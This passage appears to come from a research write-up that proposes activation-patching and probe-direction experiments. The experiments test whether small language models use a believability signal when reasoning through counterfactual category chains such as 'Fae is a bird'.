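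A second test could keep the statement the same and change only its believability. The experimenter would take the hidden states at "Fae is a bird" from a prompt where Fae is a parrot and insert them where Fae is a cat. If the model then objected to the statement less often, information about believability at that point would be affecting its behaviour. The saved states might also contain other information about parrots, so a narrower version would change only the part that the believability probe detects:

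h_new = h + [(h_parrot − h) · u] u

Here u is the probe's direction, scaled to length 1. If this small change had the same effect as the full swap, the model would be using the property the probe found.

To study position, the experimenter could compare two three-hop chains that both start from "Fae is a siamese":

- **Siameses are birds**, birds are wumpuses, wumpuses are impuses.
- Siameses are cats, **cats are birds**, birds are impuses.

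Each chain contains one false rule and one unbelievable statement, at hop 1 in the first chain and hop 2 in the second. Each chain would need a matching version about mammals to provide the swapped states. The first chain has an extra invented category, so each chain also needs its own control without a belief conflict. This comparison omits the final hop, as the earlier ones did, because that hop's statement is also the answer.

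The test works only when the model writes the conflicting statement. If it refuses or writes "Fae is a mammal" instead of following the rule, there is no correct statement to replace. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane could use 224 of 250 runs from Qwen3-4B but only 120 of 250 from Qwen3-1.7B, even without a belief conflict. In this experiment, the excluded runs would include those where belief interfered most. The experimenter should therefore report the number of excluded runs at each position along with the swap results.
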